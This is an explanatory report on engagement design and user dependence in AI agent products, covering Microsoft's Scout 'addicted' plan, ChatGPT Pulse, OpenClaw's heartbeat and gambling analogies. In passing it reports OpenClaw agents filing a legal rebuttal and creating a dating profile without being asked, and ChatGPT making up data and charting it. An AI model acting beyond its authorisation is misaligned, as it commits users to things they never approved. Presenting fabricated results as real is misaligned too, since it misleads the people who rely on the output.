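# Engagement Design in AI Agent Products and the Risk of User Dependence

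## What agent products are, and what engagement and dependence mean

An AI agent is a system that runs a language model over several steps towards a goal and gives it tools, such as a web browser, files or email. During 2026 the large AI companies tried to turn agents into products for people who do not program. Like most software makers, these companies want users to come back. Engagement design refers to the choices they make to encourage this, such as which features new users see first and when the product sends a message unprompted. Some of these choices make the product better, while others may leave people unable to manage without it, and the company can earn money from both.

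The issue reached the press in June 2026 through Scout, which Microsoft announced on 2 June as an "always-on personal agent" for its Microsoft 365 office software. Scout runs on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had gone viral earlier in the year. Mitchell reported in *Microsoft launches Scout personal agent for 365 work* (2026) that Scout stays active in the background and acts under its own identity, within permissions that the user and the employer set. Semafor mentioned ordinary tasks such as scheduling meetings around work and private calendars, reminding people of things they had let slip, filing expenses and ordering lunch.

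On the same day, the news site 404 Media published passages from an internal plan for the product in *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to Its New AI Assistant* (Koebler and Maiberg, 2026). The article quoted the plan's summary line, "Three phases from addictive app to agentic platform", and the title of phase one, "Make people addicted." In that phase, the team was to keep shipping the app, then still called ClawPilot, and "build the skill and tool ecosystem that makes people depend on it daily". Connections to other AI tools and new features would come in the later phases. The plan carried the names of two executives, Omar Shahine, who leads the Scout project, and Jakob Werner. A note said that they had written it with an AI and that a human had verified every sentence. The word "addicted" may therefore have come from a language model, but by the planners' account a person reviewed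 it and kept it.

Microsoft had been testing the app on its own staff since March. The planners counted more than 1,000 employees using it, including the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Shahine reported "Daily Usage with High Retention and intensity of usage". Of two employees who spoke anonymously to Koebler and Maiberg, one found the language "very troubling". The other suggested that every large technology company wants its software to be addictive, and said Microsoft was luckily rather bad at it.

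Nadella replied two days later in a message to about fifty top engineers, according to The Decoder's *Satya Nadella publicly torches a VP's plan*. "This is absolutely a non goal!" he wrote, adding that he was not sure what the document was and that whoever was writing and leaking such nonsense might want to work elsewhere. 404 Media's *Satya Nadella 'Not Sure' Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI* responded that the writer was known to be Shahine, the corporate vice president in charge of Scout, who had announced the product on Microsoft's own blog. Before publication, Microsoft had answered the reporters' questions about addiction with a link to that announcement. It gave other outlets a fuller statement, which Simons printed in *Microsoft literally wants to 'make people addicted' to AI* (2026). The statement described Scout as helping people get tasks done and "not encouraging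 dependency", and added, "Our goal isn't more screen time. It's more time back."

Increasing screen time was probably never the plan's goal. Kotaku argued that "addicted" in the plan meant dependent, not that office workers would crave one more automated email at midnight. The text of phase one supports this reading, since it describes people depending on the app daily and sets no target for hours. Microsoft also has less reason than most companies to maximize hours of use. Advertising turns attention directly into revenue, and *Should AI Be Addictive?* (Battelle, 2026) observes that Microsoft has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies. But an agent can save people time and still become something they cannot work without. Microsoft's denial of "dependency" does address that charge, but both the denial and the plan are statements of intent, not evidence of how Scout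 affects its users.

### Agents, chatbots and companion apps

In *Introducing Microsoft Scout*, Shahine distinguishes agents from chatbots: "Most systems still stop at answering the question." A chatbot replies to a message and then stops. If someone asks it about an overfull week, it will suggest what to cut. An agent with access to the calendar can find the clashes, propose specific changes, write to the other people involved and move the meetings, checking after each step whether it worked.

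Tools make this possible, but they also make errors more serious. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, calls for more transparency because acting on a user's behalf may amplify the consequences of a mistake. A bad suggestion wastes a minute of the reader's time, but a wrongly cancelled meeting wastes an afternoon for several people, and the user may be the last to find out.

Agents also keep notes from one session to the next about projects, colleagues and habits. Chatbots now have some memory too, so the difference is one of degree, and good memory is hard to build. In an interview that Microsoft published, Shahine recalled telling ChatGPT that his children were 17 and 13, then finding a year later that the stored ages hadn't changed. Werner's solution was a layered memory that keeps facts the user needs repeatedly and lets unused ones fade. With memory, an agent can ask the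 user fewer questions. If its notes show which of two Annas the user usually means, for example, it can send the invitation without checking.

Some agent products also contact the user first. Phone apps have sent reminders for years, so Lin overstates the difference in *What We Learned from OpenClaw* when writing, "Every other AI product waits for you. OpenClaw reaches out." But an ordinary reminder goes off at a time that somebody set, whereas a proactive agent can decide when to make contact based on what it has found in the user's mail. For instance, it can notice that a decision has stalled for a week and message the user with a draft reply. Lucek tries to combine all these features in one definition of what enthusiasts call a "claw": a persistent agent with an open-ended digital environment to work in, a messaging channel to its user, and the memory, skills and initiative to keep operating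 by itself.

A companion app is a chatbot that its maker sells as a friend, partner or confidant. Like an agent, it may remember its user and send the first message, but people use a companion for the conversation itself and an agent to get a task done, such as filing expenses. A long conversation with an agent often means that the task has gone wrong. Most of the measured harm to users comes from companion chatbots, and because people want such different things from the two products, a finding about one is only weak evidence about the other. The categories do overlap somewhat. For example, users of the agent Scout name their own copy, and the one in a launch demonstration was called Sebastian, according to *Microsoft запускає Scout* (Сизов, 2026).

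### How makers measure engagement

Engagement means how often, how long and how intensely people use a product, as its maker measures it. The most common measures are daily and monthly active users, the number of different people who do something in the product in a given day or month. Dividing daily users by monthly users gives a rough measure of habit. If 1,000 people use an agent in a thirty-day month, and an average of 200 use it each day, the ratio is 20 per cent and the average user was active on six days. Session length is the time from opening the product to leaving it.

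Retention is the share of users who stay over a period, and churn is the share who leave. Analysts usually calculate both by cohort, for example by taking everyone who started in January and measuring what percentage is still active in each later month. If 300 of 1,000 January starters use the product in February, one-month retention is 30 per cent and churn is 70 per cent. The result depends on how "still active" is defined. In an analysis of how people use AI models, the investment firm a16z counted users as retained if they came back in any later month, even after a gap, which gives a higher figure than requiring use in every month.

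Makers care about retention more than almost any other metric. Kim (2024), in *7 Ways AI-Native Companies Can Improve User Retention*, written for the same firm, called it the lifeblood of an app and the hardest number to improve. Retention seems to be harder for AI products than for most others. AI Journal quoted figures for 2026 from RevenueCat, a company that handles app subscriptions, showing that AI apps converted free trials into paid subscriptions at a rate 52 per cent higher than other apps, but kept only 21.1 per cent of subscribers over a year, against 30.7 per cent for the others. Figures like these can lead a product team to look for ways to keep users, even if it has no bad intentions.

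Some agent designers look at the first exchanges. ZURB's *Your Agent's First Reply Is a Retention Decision* recommends tracking whether a new user sends a second message. It cites data from the analytics company Amplitude in which people who sent two or more messages in their first week stayed at 2.5 times the rate of people who sent one. These data support the advice less than they appear to, because people with a real task for the agent would both write twice and stay, whatever the first reply was like.

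The older counts also fit agents badly. A proactive agent may work all night for someone who then reads its summary in forty seconds, and it is unclear whether that is a short session or a long one. Shahine's phrase "intensity of usage" covered chats, queries, workflows and skills, and the last two are things a user builds once and leaves running. Even the number of users depends on what counts as use. The planners wrote that more than 1,000 employees were using the app, while Microsoft later wrote that thousands had downloaded it within a couple of weeks. The figures may come from different dates, but they also measure different things, since a person can download an agent without using it.

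### Reliance, dependence and addiction

Suppose an events manager has an agent draft her budgets. For the first few months, she checks every draft against the suppliers' quotes and corrects it, which takes about an hour a day. When the service fails one morning, she builds the budget herself, though slowly. Her use of the agent is reliance, meaning regular use of a system for something the user needs, and it is as sensible as relying on an accountant.

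A year later she approves the drafts without reading them. She has taken on twice as many events and no longer has time to do the work by hand. When the service fails again, she finds that she has forgotten how to set the reserve for cost overruns. Dependence is reliance that has become compulsive, crowds out the alternatives or leaves the user less able to do without the system, and the last two are now true of her. She became dependent gradually, while her time with the agent fell from an hour a day to ten minutes.

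The remaining form is compulsive use, which can occur without any loss of skill. If the manager opened the agent at midnight to see what it had done, resolved to stop, and opened it again the next night, she would be struggling to control her own behaviour, even if she were still good at budgets. Clinical addiction is narrower. A clinician diagnoses it from a lasting loss of control together with serious harm to a person's health, work or relationships. A daily habit does not meet that standard, and by that standard the heading in the Scout plan was imprecise. The planners were describing at least reliance, and possibly dependence.

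Hours of use cannot distinguish these cases. In the manager's story they would be misleading, because the agent took over more of the work as she became less able to do it. Kaul, a product manager at Microsoft, published a real example in the same month as the Scout affair. *Antrhopic's Fable 5 launched this week* describes how Kaul lost twelve hours at a stretch to configuring a coding agent, and joked about having half turned into an addict. Kaul had also built a small WhatsApp agent for logging meals, which took seconds a day. It estimated nutrients, pointed out gaps and suggested what to eat next. Kaul at first found it "easy and useful", but was soon following its suggestions without thinking, an attitude the essay calls "just do what it says". Anyone checking a usage log for heavy use would notice the twelve hours but not the meal agent. Kaul suspected that turning the meal agent into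 a real partner in thinking would have taken many more hours of the same tinkering. One person's essay cannot show how users in general behave, but it does show that the time someone spends on an agent may not reflect how much judgement they give up to it.

To separate the cases, it is more useful to ask what happens when the service is down for a week, whether the user has tried to cut back and failed, and what the user has stopped doing or can no longer do. A maker's dashboard shows hardly any of this, and retention can be high whatever the answers are. The pilot figures for Scout are equally consistent with Microsoft's staff having found a useful tool and with their having begun to lose the ability to manage their own calendars.

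Not all dependence is a design fault. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), a review of research on how people work with agents, repeats a recommendation that designers keep the dependency they induce to the minimum necessary and remove features that add to it needlessly. This implies that a useful agent will create some dependence, but it is hard to decide how much is necessary. Memory spares users from repeating themselves, and it also creates a switching cost, the time, data or convenience they lose by moving to another product. Lin wrote of OpenClaw's memory that switching costs "compound daily" and called it a business model. The same stored notes produce both effects, so a maker cannot remove the switching cost and keep the benefit, but could reduce the cost a good deal by letting users take their notes elsewhere.

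A dark pattern is a design that steers users against their own interests for the benefit of the product's maker, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to end. Whether a feature is a dark pattern depends on whose interest it serves, so the same feature can be one in some uses and not in others. A message that a flight has changed helps the traveller, but a message with no news, which an agent sends because its user has been away for three days, mostly helps the maker retain users.

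### Three design principles

Among the ways to bring people back to an agent, three have an obvious appeal to designers and an obvious potential for misuse.

Predictable surprise means the user knows something rewarding will come but does not know what it will be. For example, a household that subscribes to a weekly vegetable box knows it will arrive on Friday but does not know which vegetables are inside until someone opens it.

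Staged disclosure, which designers more often call progressive disclosure, means showing a product's abilities a few at a time as the user gains experience. The design site UX Tigers compares it to a workshop with the daily tools on the bench and the specialized ones in labelled drawers underneath.

Uneven user effort is a division of work in which the user does far less than the agent, or works only at a few chosen points. The usual example is cake mix. In the version of the story in Digital Native's *The Egg Theory, Applied*, the mix sold much better once its makers had the cook add an egg.

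In the parts of the Scout plan that Koebler and Maiberg quoted, Shahine and Werner used none of these three terms. The order of the plan's phases, with habit first and new features afterwards, comes closest to staged disclosure. But the phases schedule company releases that would be the same for everyone, while staged disclosure depends on each user's progress. The three principles developed separately in product design and have no known author as a set, and designers still disagree about them. Nesrine Changuel, in an interview with Aakash about AI products, cited research that treats delight as a combination of joy and surprise, and recommended building for it. Kaul wants product teams to treat a surprise in a work tool as a bug, because its users need the same result every time.

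## Predictable surprise: rewards that are expected but not known in advance

Changuel and Kaul disagree about surprise partly because they are thinking of different parts of a product. A designer can fix the timing and format of an agent's messages and let the content vary, as with the vegetable box. Few people want to wonder whether their agent moved a meeting, but many would be glad to hear about a cheaper train they had not thought to look for.

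### A fixed time and fresh content

OpenAI tried this combination with ChatGPT Pulse, released to Pro subscribers in September 2025. Each night ChatGPT did research based on the user's past chats, stored memories and feedback, plus their email and calendar if connected. In the morning it presented the results as a set of cards. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) mentions dinner ideas, next steps in training for a triathlon and a reminder to buy a birthday present. The set ended with the words "That's all for today", and each card disappeared after a day unless the user saved it or asked a question about it.

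The fixed parts help people trust the product. People who know that the briefing comes at breakfast have no reason to look for it at eleven, and if they know the layout, they can find the one useful card in a few seconds. For similar reasons, the small design site agentxlair recommends that an agent's summaries always follow one pattern, such as a single-line summary, a few bullet points and a suggested next step.

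The changing content gives people a reason to come back. OpenAI argued that a chatbot that only answers questions can help only with what its users know to ask about. Isaac Seiler, a student who tried Pulse early, had talked to ChatGPT about fitting time off around a grant period in Taiwan. The next day, Pulse sent Seiler a card about timing those plans to the release of train tickets, which Seiler would never have thought to look up. OpenAI chose this example for its announcement, so it shows Pulse at its best.

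If occasional finds like this are valuable enough, an agent may not need daily use. Google's co-founder Larry Page used a "toothbrush test" to pick products, asking whether people would use them at least twice a day. Every's *The Magic Minimum for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an agent need only provide enough unexpected value, once or twice a month, that customers would not want to give it up. A company that believed this would have little reason to push for daily visits.

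*OpenAI launches ChatGPT Pulse to proactively write you morning briefs* (Zeff, 2025) reported that Pulse offered five to ten briefs and aimed to get people checking ChatGPT first thing in the morning, as they might check social media. *ChatGPT Pulse is here*, in Tom's Guide, described it as meant to keep people chatting and left readers to judge whether it was "chatbait". OpenAI said Pulse was meant "to work for you, not to keep you scrolling". The design fits both views. Unlike an endless feed, Pulse ended with a closing message, which gave people a natural place to stop. But that message also previewed the next day's topics, and each card disappeared after a day, which penalized anyone who skipped a morning.

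In June 2026 OpenAI retired Pulse and told users to set up a scheduled task if they still wanted a daily briefing. The reason given in OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, is that proactive features had proved most useful when they were "personalized, action-oriented, and steerable by the user". The page also mentions "strong engagement" with tasks but doesn't give the number of people who read Pulse's cards. The new tasks can watch a website or connected app and, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Scheduled tasks rollout* (2026), notify the user only when something meaningful changes.

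### How OpenClaw's heartbeat works

OpenClaw, the open-source agent underneath Scout, has a similar watching feature called the heartbeat. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, explained the feature's origin in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*. He had given the agent full access to his system and wanted to go a little further, so he set it up to receive the prompt "surprise me" every half hour. He later made the instruction more specific.

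Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that an always-on agent spends most of its time asleep. It wakes when a timer or an outside event triggers it, does one stretch of work, saves some notes and goes back to sleep. OpenClaw's timer goes off every 30 minutes by default. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the program skips the turn if the time falls outside any active hours the user has set, if the agent is busy with other work, or if the checklist file exists but is empty. Otherwise it prompts the model to read the checklist, follow it strictly and leave alone any old tasks from earlier chats.

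The user writes the checklist or asks the agent to write it. In one sample, the agent checks for urgent unread email every 30 minutes and for meetings that need preparation every two hours. If the model finds nothing that needs attention, it replies with a fixed code, which the program discards, so the user sees nothing. If it finds something, it writes an alert, which the program sends to the user's chosen channel, such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The default channel is "none", so a new installation runs its checks without messaging anyone until the user picks a channel.

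In *Four Things OpenClaw Got Right*, the blogger deadneurons considers the heartbeat the main reason people say the agent "feels alive", and estimates that 48 checks a day on a cheap model cost roughly half a cent. OpenClaw has a separate scheduler for jobs at fixed times. One user, in Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, describes getting a briefing every morning and nudges about work twice a week. The briefing is predictable surprise in the strict sense, since the user knows when it will come but not what will be in it. The user knows roughly what could trigger a heartbeat alert, because the triggers are on the checklist, but not when one will come.

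Another sample checklist in the documentation includes "a lightweight check-in" during the day "if nothing else is pending". A user who copies it will get some messages that contain no news, despite the rule about staying silent. OpenClaw is free and Steinberger was losing money on it at the time, so a wish to retain paying customers cannot explain this. He seems to like the effect. When he was in hospital for a shoulder operation, the agent, which had rarely used the heartbeat to write to him, asked if he was okay. Steinberger found that such messages made it "a lot more relatable", though he also called them "a little creepy or weird or interesting". His operation gave the agent a reason to write, but it is harder to find a reason for a message that it sends because nothing else is pending.

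### The case for predictable interfaces

The copywriter Magnus Eriksen argues in UXmatters' *Stop Designing for Delight When Users Just Want Predictable User Interfaces* (2026) that most people open an application to finish a task and want it to behave as it did last time. A playful animation that delays feedback by half a second seems harmless to a designer who sees it once or twice in testing, but a user may sit through it dozens of times a day, even after the novelty has worn off.

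Eriksen criticizes animations, clever wording and unusual navigation. Most of this criticism would not apply to Pulse, since its layout stayed the same, but content can lose its novelty too. By the hundredth briefing, a user has learned how often the cards are worth reading and may skip them. A fixed delivery time can make this worse, because the agent has to send a briefing even on days when it has found little of interest.

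With agents, surprising actions are a bigger problem than surprising animations. UNU Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine* collects stories from OpenClaw's early users. One agent negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email while its owner slept. Another filed a legal rebuttal to an insurer's refusal without anyone asking it to, and another set up a dating profile for its owner and began screening matches. Kaul's rule that a surprise is a bug makes sense for actions like these, which may commit the user to something. It is less convincing for a briefing, where an unwanted item takes a few seconds to read.

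Neither side has much data about surprising content. In *Surprise me!*, Lin, Trilling and colleagues studied news recommenders that deliberately include unexpected stories, and noted that little was known about how readers respond to them.

### Reinforcement schedules and the Hook model

Some critics worry less about irritation than about habits that people struggle to control. They draw on experiments by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who put rats and pigeons in boxes with a lever or disc that released food. How often the animals pressed depended heavily on the reinforcement schedule, the rule that determined which presses earned food. On a fixed-ratio schedule, food comes after a set number of presses, say ten. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number may also average ten, but it might be two one time and twenty-three the next. On an interval schedule, the first press after a certain wait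 earns food, and earlier presses earn nothing.

Animals on a fixed ratio tend to pause after each reward, when the next one is still many presses away. On a variable ratio, any press might bring food, so they press quickly and pause less. They also persist longer once the food stops, because they are used to long runs without a reward. Slot machines use this kind of schedule, as do loot boxes, video game items whose contents players discover only after opening them. *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* cites experiments in which animals that had received unpredictable rewards later made riskier choices than animals on a fixed schedule.

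In *Engineered highs*, Clark and Zack (2023) consider how an activity can become addictive when no drug is involved. They start from theories in which drugs act directly on the brain's dopamine signalling and so make the cues around them increasingly attractive. They suggest that variable rewards in gambling may set off a similar learning process. Its strength seems to depend on how the uncertainty plays out over time, especially how it resolves, and on how often the person goes through it. Faster activities allow more repetitions. At six seconds a spin, a slot machine gives 600 results an hour, while an agent that takes six minutes over each task gives ten and a morning briefing gives one a day.

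Slowing a product down does not necessarily make it safe, however. *Why are Some Games Addictive?* (James et al., 2016), which reports an experiment with a simulated slot machine, cites earlier findings that longer gaps between trials make it easier to acquire a conditioned behaviour. A slower agent gives its user fewer trials, but the user might learn more from each.

Agent products also put users on different reinforcement schedules. A morning briefing resembles a fixed interval, because checking again before the next morning brings nothing new. A heartbeat alert arrives regardless of what the user does, so it doesn't reward any particular action unless the user starts opening the app to check for alerts. A coding agent is closest to a variable ratio, because the developer prompts it repeatedly without knowing which prompt will produce a working program.

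Product designers mostly know these ideas through Nir Eyal's 2014 book *Hooked*, which arranges them into a four-step loop. A trigger, such as a notification, prompts an action, such as opening an app. The action brings a variable reward, and the user then invests something in the product, which makes them more likely to return. *How the 'Hook Model' Can Turn Customers Into Addicts* (Entis, 2017) uses Instagram as the example. People come to see what their friends are doing, post a photo, receive a varying number of likes and build up a profile. Kaul explains that designers hope the trigger will eventually become internal, so that a moment of boredom is enough to start the loop.

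Eyal did not think that this amounted to making addicts. In the discussion Entis reported, he called most talk of technology addiction "way overblown" and argued that people are "easy to persuade but hard to coerce". This does not really answer the objection, because a person who has tried and failed to cut back has a problem even if nobody coerced them. Eyal did concede that products people use infrequently do not need a hook. An agent that reads invoices in the background could be one of those products.

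Steinberger said a non-technical friend was "hooked" within a few days of getting OpenClaw. The friend built little tools, texted about everything he had learned and upgraded to a $200 subscription. Steinberger took this as evidence that he had "built something that captures people". The friend's behavior fits the Hook model, but someone who had found a very useful tool might behave the same way.

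### Prediction error

Surprise can be defined more precisely as prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. In animal experiments, the activity of dopamine neurons follows this quantity fairly closely. A reward better than expected gives a positive error and encourages the behaviour that led to it, while a disappointing one does the opposite. Even a large reward produces hardly any error if the animal fully expects it.

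Suppose an agent's tasks are worth 10 to the user when they succeed and nothing when they fail. At a 50 per cent success rate, a user who knows the odds expects 5 from each attempt, so a success gives a prediction error of +5 and a failure gives −5. At 95 per cent, the user expects 9.5, so a success gives an error of only +0.5 and a failure gives −9.5.

| Success rate | Expected reward | Error on success | Error on failure | Average size of error |
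|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | +5 | −5 | 5 |
| 80% | 8 | +2 | −8 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 9.5 | +0.5 | −9.5 | 0.95 |

The last column shows the average size of the error, regardless of sign, with each error weighted by how often it occurs. At a 95 per cent success rate, this is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 9.5 = 0.95. In general, if a task is worth V and succeeds with probability p, the average is 2 × V × p × (1 − p), which is largest when success and failure are equally likely.

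If intermittent success makes agents compelling, more reliable agents should be less compelling. Their remaining failures will be rarer but more surprising, and users who no longer expect failures may not look for them. Anthropic already credits recent models with better judgement about what users want and when to check in with them.

The effect may not disappear, because people may respond to a better agent by giving it harder or larger tasks. Somebody whose agent now succeeds at 95 per cent of their old tasks might move on to tasks where it succeeds half the time, and the average error would go back to 5. If they instead hand over tasks worth 100 each rather than 10, the average error at 95 per cent reliability is 9.5, nearly twice what it was for the small tasks at 50 per cent.

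Content can also surprise users even when the agent is perfectly reliable. Suppose a briefing arrives every morning, but is worth 8 to its reader on half the days and 2 on the other half. The reader expects 5, so every briefing is 3 better or 3 worse than expected. Fixing the agent's mistakes would not change this, because the variation comes from what happened overnight and how much of it the reader cares about.

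### Coding agents and "dark flow"

The comparison with gambling is most plausible for coding agents, since a developer can prompt one dozens of times in an evening. Thomas (2026) makes the argument at length in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*. Vibe coding means getting an AI to produce large amounts of code, often without intending anyone to read it. Thomas begins with flow, a state of absorbed concentration that the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi described in the 1970s. Flow requires a challenge that matches the person's skill and clear feedback on how well they are doing. Gambling can absorb people without meeting either condition, which gambling addiction researchers call dark flow.

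Modern slot machines are designed to hide losses. On a machine that plays up to 20 lines at once, a player might bet 20 cents and get 15 back. The player has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays the sounds of a win, and the player's body reacts much as it would to a real one. This is called a loss disguised as a win. Thomas sees something similar when an agent produces hundreds of lines of code that look like progress but later turn out to contain hidden bugs or to be too complex to modify. Suppose an agent writes in ten minutes what would have taken the developer three hours, and the developer then spends four hours repairing it, a little at a time, over the next month. The developer saw the saving immediately but has lost more than an hour overall.

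Thomas's main example is the software developer Armin Ronacher, who wrote that he lost sleep and spent two months prompting Claude excessively. Ronacher felt great about many of the tools he built, then realized that he was not using them or that they did not work as he had thought.

One developer describes a different experience in the essay *Working with agents doesn't feel like flow*, reporting that they have never entered flow with an agent and don't lose track of time. The work felt more like playing a game, in which the developer sets a direction, watches what happens, steps in and tries again. This counts against dark flow as a general description of working with agents, but it is only partly reassuring, because one of the essay's closest comparisons is to roguelikes, games that players restart from the beginning each time they fail and that can also be hard to stop playing.

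### How far the slot-machine comparison holds

Prompting an AI agent resembles playing a slot machine in a few respects. The result is uncertain, trying again takes almost no effort, and it can be hard to tell a good result from a bad one. Kaul argues that nobody has to design this, because an agent that succeeds on one run and fails on the next is already a slot machine. But a casino profits from a machine that usually fails to pay, while an AI company would prefer its agent to succeed every time. Thomas's statement that language models, like slot machines, are "explicitly engineered" to maximize a psychological reaction therefore goes too far if it means that their failures are engineered too.

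Agents also produce things that people can use. A slot machine returns less than players put in, on average, so players come out ahead only if they stop at a lucky moment. Somebody who keeps prompting an agent may finish with a program that saves them an hour every week. The output can disappoint, as Ronacher's did, but a developer can find out by testing it.

Skill is a harder case. Steinberger compares working with agents to learning the guitar, and recommends spending a week with a new model to develop a feel for it. Thomas would reply that roulette players have elaborate systems too, and that vibe coding gives people a false sense of control. Both could be right about different users. One could test this by comparing how experienced and inexperienced people do with the same agent on the same tasks. Experience does not improve results at roulette, but it very probably does with agents,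 though perhaps by less than experienced users believe.

Unlike a gambler, a user on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for another attempt until they reach the plan's limit, so they have no stake to lose each time. This removes most of the financial harm of gambling, but it also removes a signal to stop, since a gambler eventually runs out of cash. The developer is spending time instead, which is easier to overlook. Heavy users may still pay more. Steinberger at one point had about seven subscriptions and was using up one a day.

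The comparison remains an analogy. Thomas and Kaul do not cite any experiment that varied an agent's success rate and measured how long people kept prompting it. A simple experiment could give two groups agents of the same average quality, one steady and the other erratic, then make both agents fail and see which group gave up first. Claims about agents should be no more confident than claims about social media, a much older product for which the basic question is still open. Gunschera and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether social media use involves the same motivational processes as established addictions, such as continuing to respond to a reward that has lost its value.

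### Timing, silence and an off switch

Designers can act before that experiment is run, because some features make a compulsive pattern less likely while taking away very little of the useful kind of surprise. One such feature is control over timing, which OpenClaw offers by letting users lengthen the heartbeat's interval or restrict it to certain hours. Restricting it to between 9 a.m. and 10 p.m. reduces the 48 daily checks to 26. However, OpenClaw sets no such hours by default, so a user who turns on alerts and changes nothing else could receive one at 3 a.m. Pulse users could request topics for the next day, but the briefing came every morning.

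The data-analysis company TextQL teaches its customers to set up both a daily digest at seven and a watcher that reports only exceptions. The company writes of the watcher, "Most days it says nothing — that's the design." Users of an agent like this do not have to do anything to find out whether there is news, so they have no action to keep repeating, as they would at a slot machine. This is true even though the agent's messages arrive less predictably than a daily digest.

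This only works if people trust that no message means nothing needs their attention. Someone whose agent has missed two urgent emails will start checking the inbox by hand, which puts them back on an unpredictable reward schedule. OpenClaw has an optional setting that shows the "nothing to report" replies, so doubtful users can at least confirm that the checks are running.

The off switch should be easy to find and should do what its name suggests. In Pulse, the switch that turned the feature off was labeled "Reference memories in Suggestions". Another, labeled "Show Pulse in new chats", sounded more like the off switch but only removed Pulse from the main window. OpenClaw users can disable the heartbeat with a single command or by setting its interval to zero. Disabling it for a week would also be an easy way for them to learn which alerts they had needed.

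## Staged disclosure: showing an agent's abilities step by step

An off switch helps only people who know what it controls, and new users of an agent rarely know most of what it can do. Software designers faced a similar problem in the early 1980s, when office workers began using word processors. The programs offered beginners every function at once, and a wrong choice could leave them in a state they did not know how to exit.

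In *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System* (1984), Carroll and Carrithers disabled functions in a commercial word processor that beginners seldom need but often trigger by mistake. Their companion paper, *Training wheels in a user interface*, reports that people learned substantially faster on the reduced version and did better on a comprehension test afterwards. A control group with the full program spent almost a quarter of its time recovering from errors that the reduced version made impossible. Catrambone and Carroll's *Learning a word processing system with training wheels and guided exploration* (1987) found that people who started on the reduced version later handled the full system's advanced editing functions better than people who had trained on the full system from the start.

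Progressive disclosure is a milder form of the same idea, because it hides functions without blocking them. A print window shows the number of copies and puts the paper settings behind a "more options" button, which anyone can press on the first day. (AI engineers also use the term for something else. In the systems that *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews, the model first sees only a skill's name and a short description, and loads the full instructions when a task calls for them. This spares the model detail, and the user may never notice.)

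### Why agents need it more

A word processor's menus list its functions, but many agents show the user only an empty text box. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues explain in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that a list would not solve the problem, because the range of tasks is wide and changes with each update, and the agent does some tasks much better than others. When they asked ChatGPT to chart a public dataset about leaves, it made up data and charted that instead. ChatGPT could sometimes browse the web, but the tool it used to run code had no internet access. A user who knew that ChatGPT could go online would still have expected a chart of the real dataset.

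In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people in the United States use an agent for the first time. Most already used generative AI daily or almost daily. The researchers had sorted 102 commercial agents by advertised use and chose a task for each of the three main categories: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and budgeting $2,000 for personal or professional development. In an hour-long video call, each participant used either OpenAI's Operator or Manus, a general-purpose agent, to try two of the tasks while thinking aloud.

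Participants generally completed the tasks and liked the agents. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, the averages ran from 69.2 for making slides with Operator to 90.6 for making them with Manus. Even so, Shome and colleagues identified five barriers:

- The agents' abilities did not match what people expected. One participant thought the agent would need source material for the slides, and was surprised when it did the research itself.
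- The agents presumed trust before earning it. Operator asked people to sign in to Google Slides before it had produced anything.
- They did not adapt to how people wanted to work. Some participants wanted a say in every slide, and others only wanted the result.
- They communicated too much. One participant described Manus's running log as "non-stop spewing".
- They failed to recognize their own limits. Operator froze or went in circles on slide-making websites, and many users did not realize that anything had gone wrong.

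The researchers also describe "prompt gambling", in which people hesitated to send a prompt because they feared a long wait and a lot of unwanted output. Despite the name, this is nearly the opposite of the compulsive prompting that Thomas compared to a slot machine.

Staging could help with some of this. Shome and colleagues recommend progressive disclosure for the agent's messages, with a simple mode that shows the finished slides and an advanced mode that shows the code behind them. They also want the agent and user to agree on a plan before work starts, which would teach people what the agent can do through a task they care about. Neither change would have fixed the freeze in Operator. OpenAI has since folded Operator into ChatGPT, and newer agents probably fail less often at such tasks, but an empty text box still shows users little about what an agent can do.

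*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, by Haiyi Zhu and three colleagues, presents 14 principles drawn from 106 research papers. Three of the four researchers tried nine products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and the companion app Character.ai, first as new users and then as returning ones. They rated how well each product followed each principle, from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). Three of the principles concern disclosure. The first is that designers should tell users about the agent's abilities and limits before first use. The second is that they should establish what kind of relationship the agent offers and provide structured onboarding before it acts. The third is that they should make the agent's intentions visible at a level of detail that suits the user.

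The products generally followed the principles for the start of use, except the one about relationships and onboarding, which averaged −0.67. Because that principle combines two demands, the score does not show which one the products neglected. They did worse on preventing unhealthy dependency, at −1.22. Three people who had helped write the principles gave these scores, so the scores are better for finding weak spots than for ranking products. The review also cites an experiment in which guided training led to significantly higher engagement with an agent than self-paced practice. Good onboarding may therefore raise a maker's engagement figures without manipulation.

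### What the user sees and what the agent may do

A product can stage which abilities it shows the user separately from which ones it permits the agent to use. For example, an agent might have permission to read, send and delete mail while its home screen offers only "Summarize my morning", so the user sees little of what it can do. Another product might list every ability on the first day but enable only reading. The second design is safer because the agent cannot misuse a permission it lacks, even if the user never reads the list.

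Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before each action. Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Such scales long predate language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea machines.

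An office agent needs only four steps. Suppose a supplier emails to move a delivery from Tuesday to Thursday. At the first step, the agent points out that the email needs an answer and that Thursday is free. At the second, it drafts the reply and leaves the user to send it. At the third, it prepares both the reply and the calendar change, then sends the reply and changes the calendar when the user clicks "approve". At the fourth, it does both without asking and reports afterwards.

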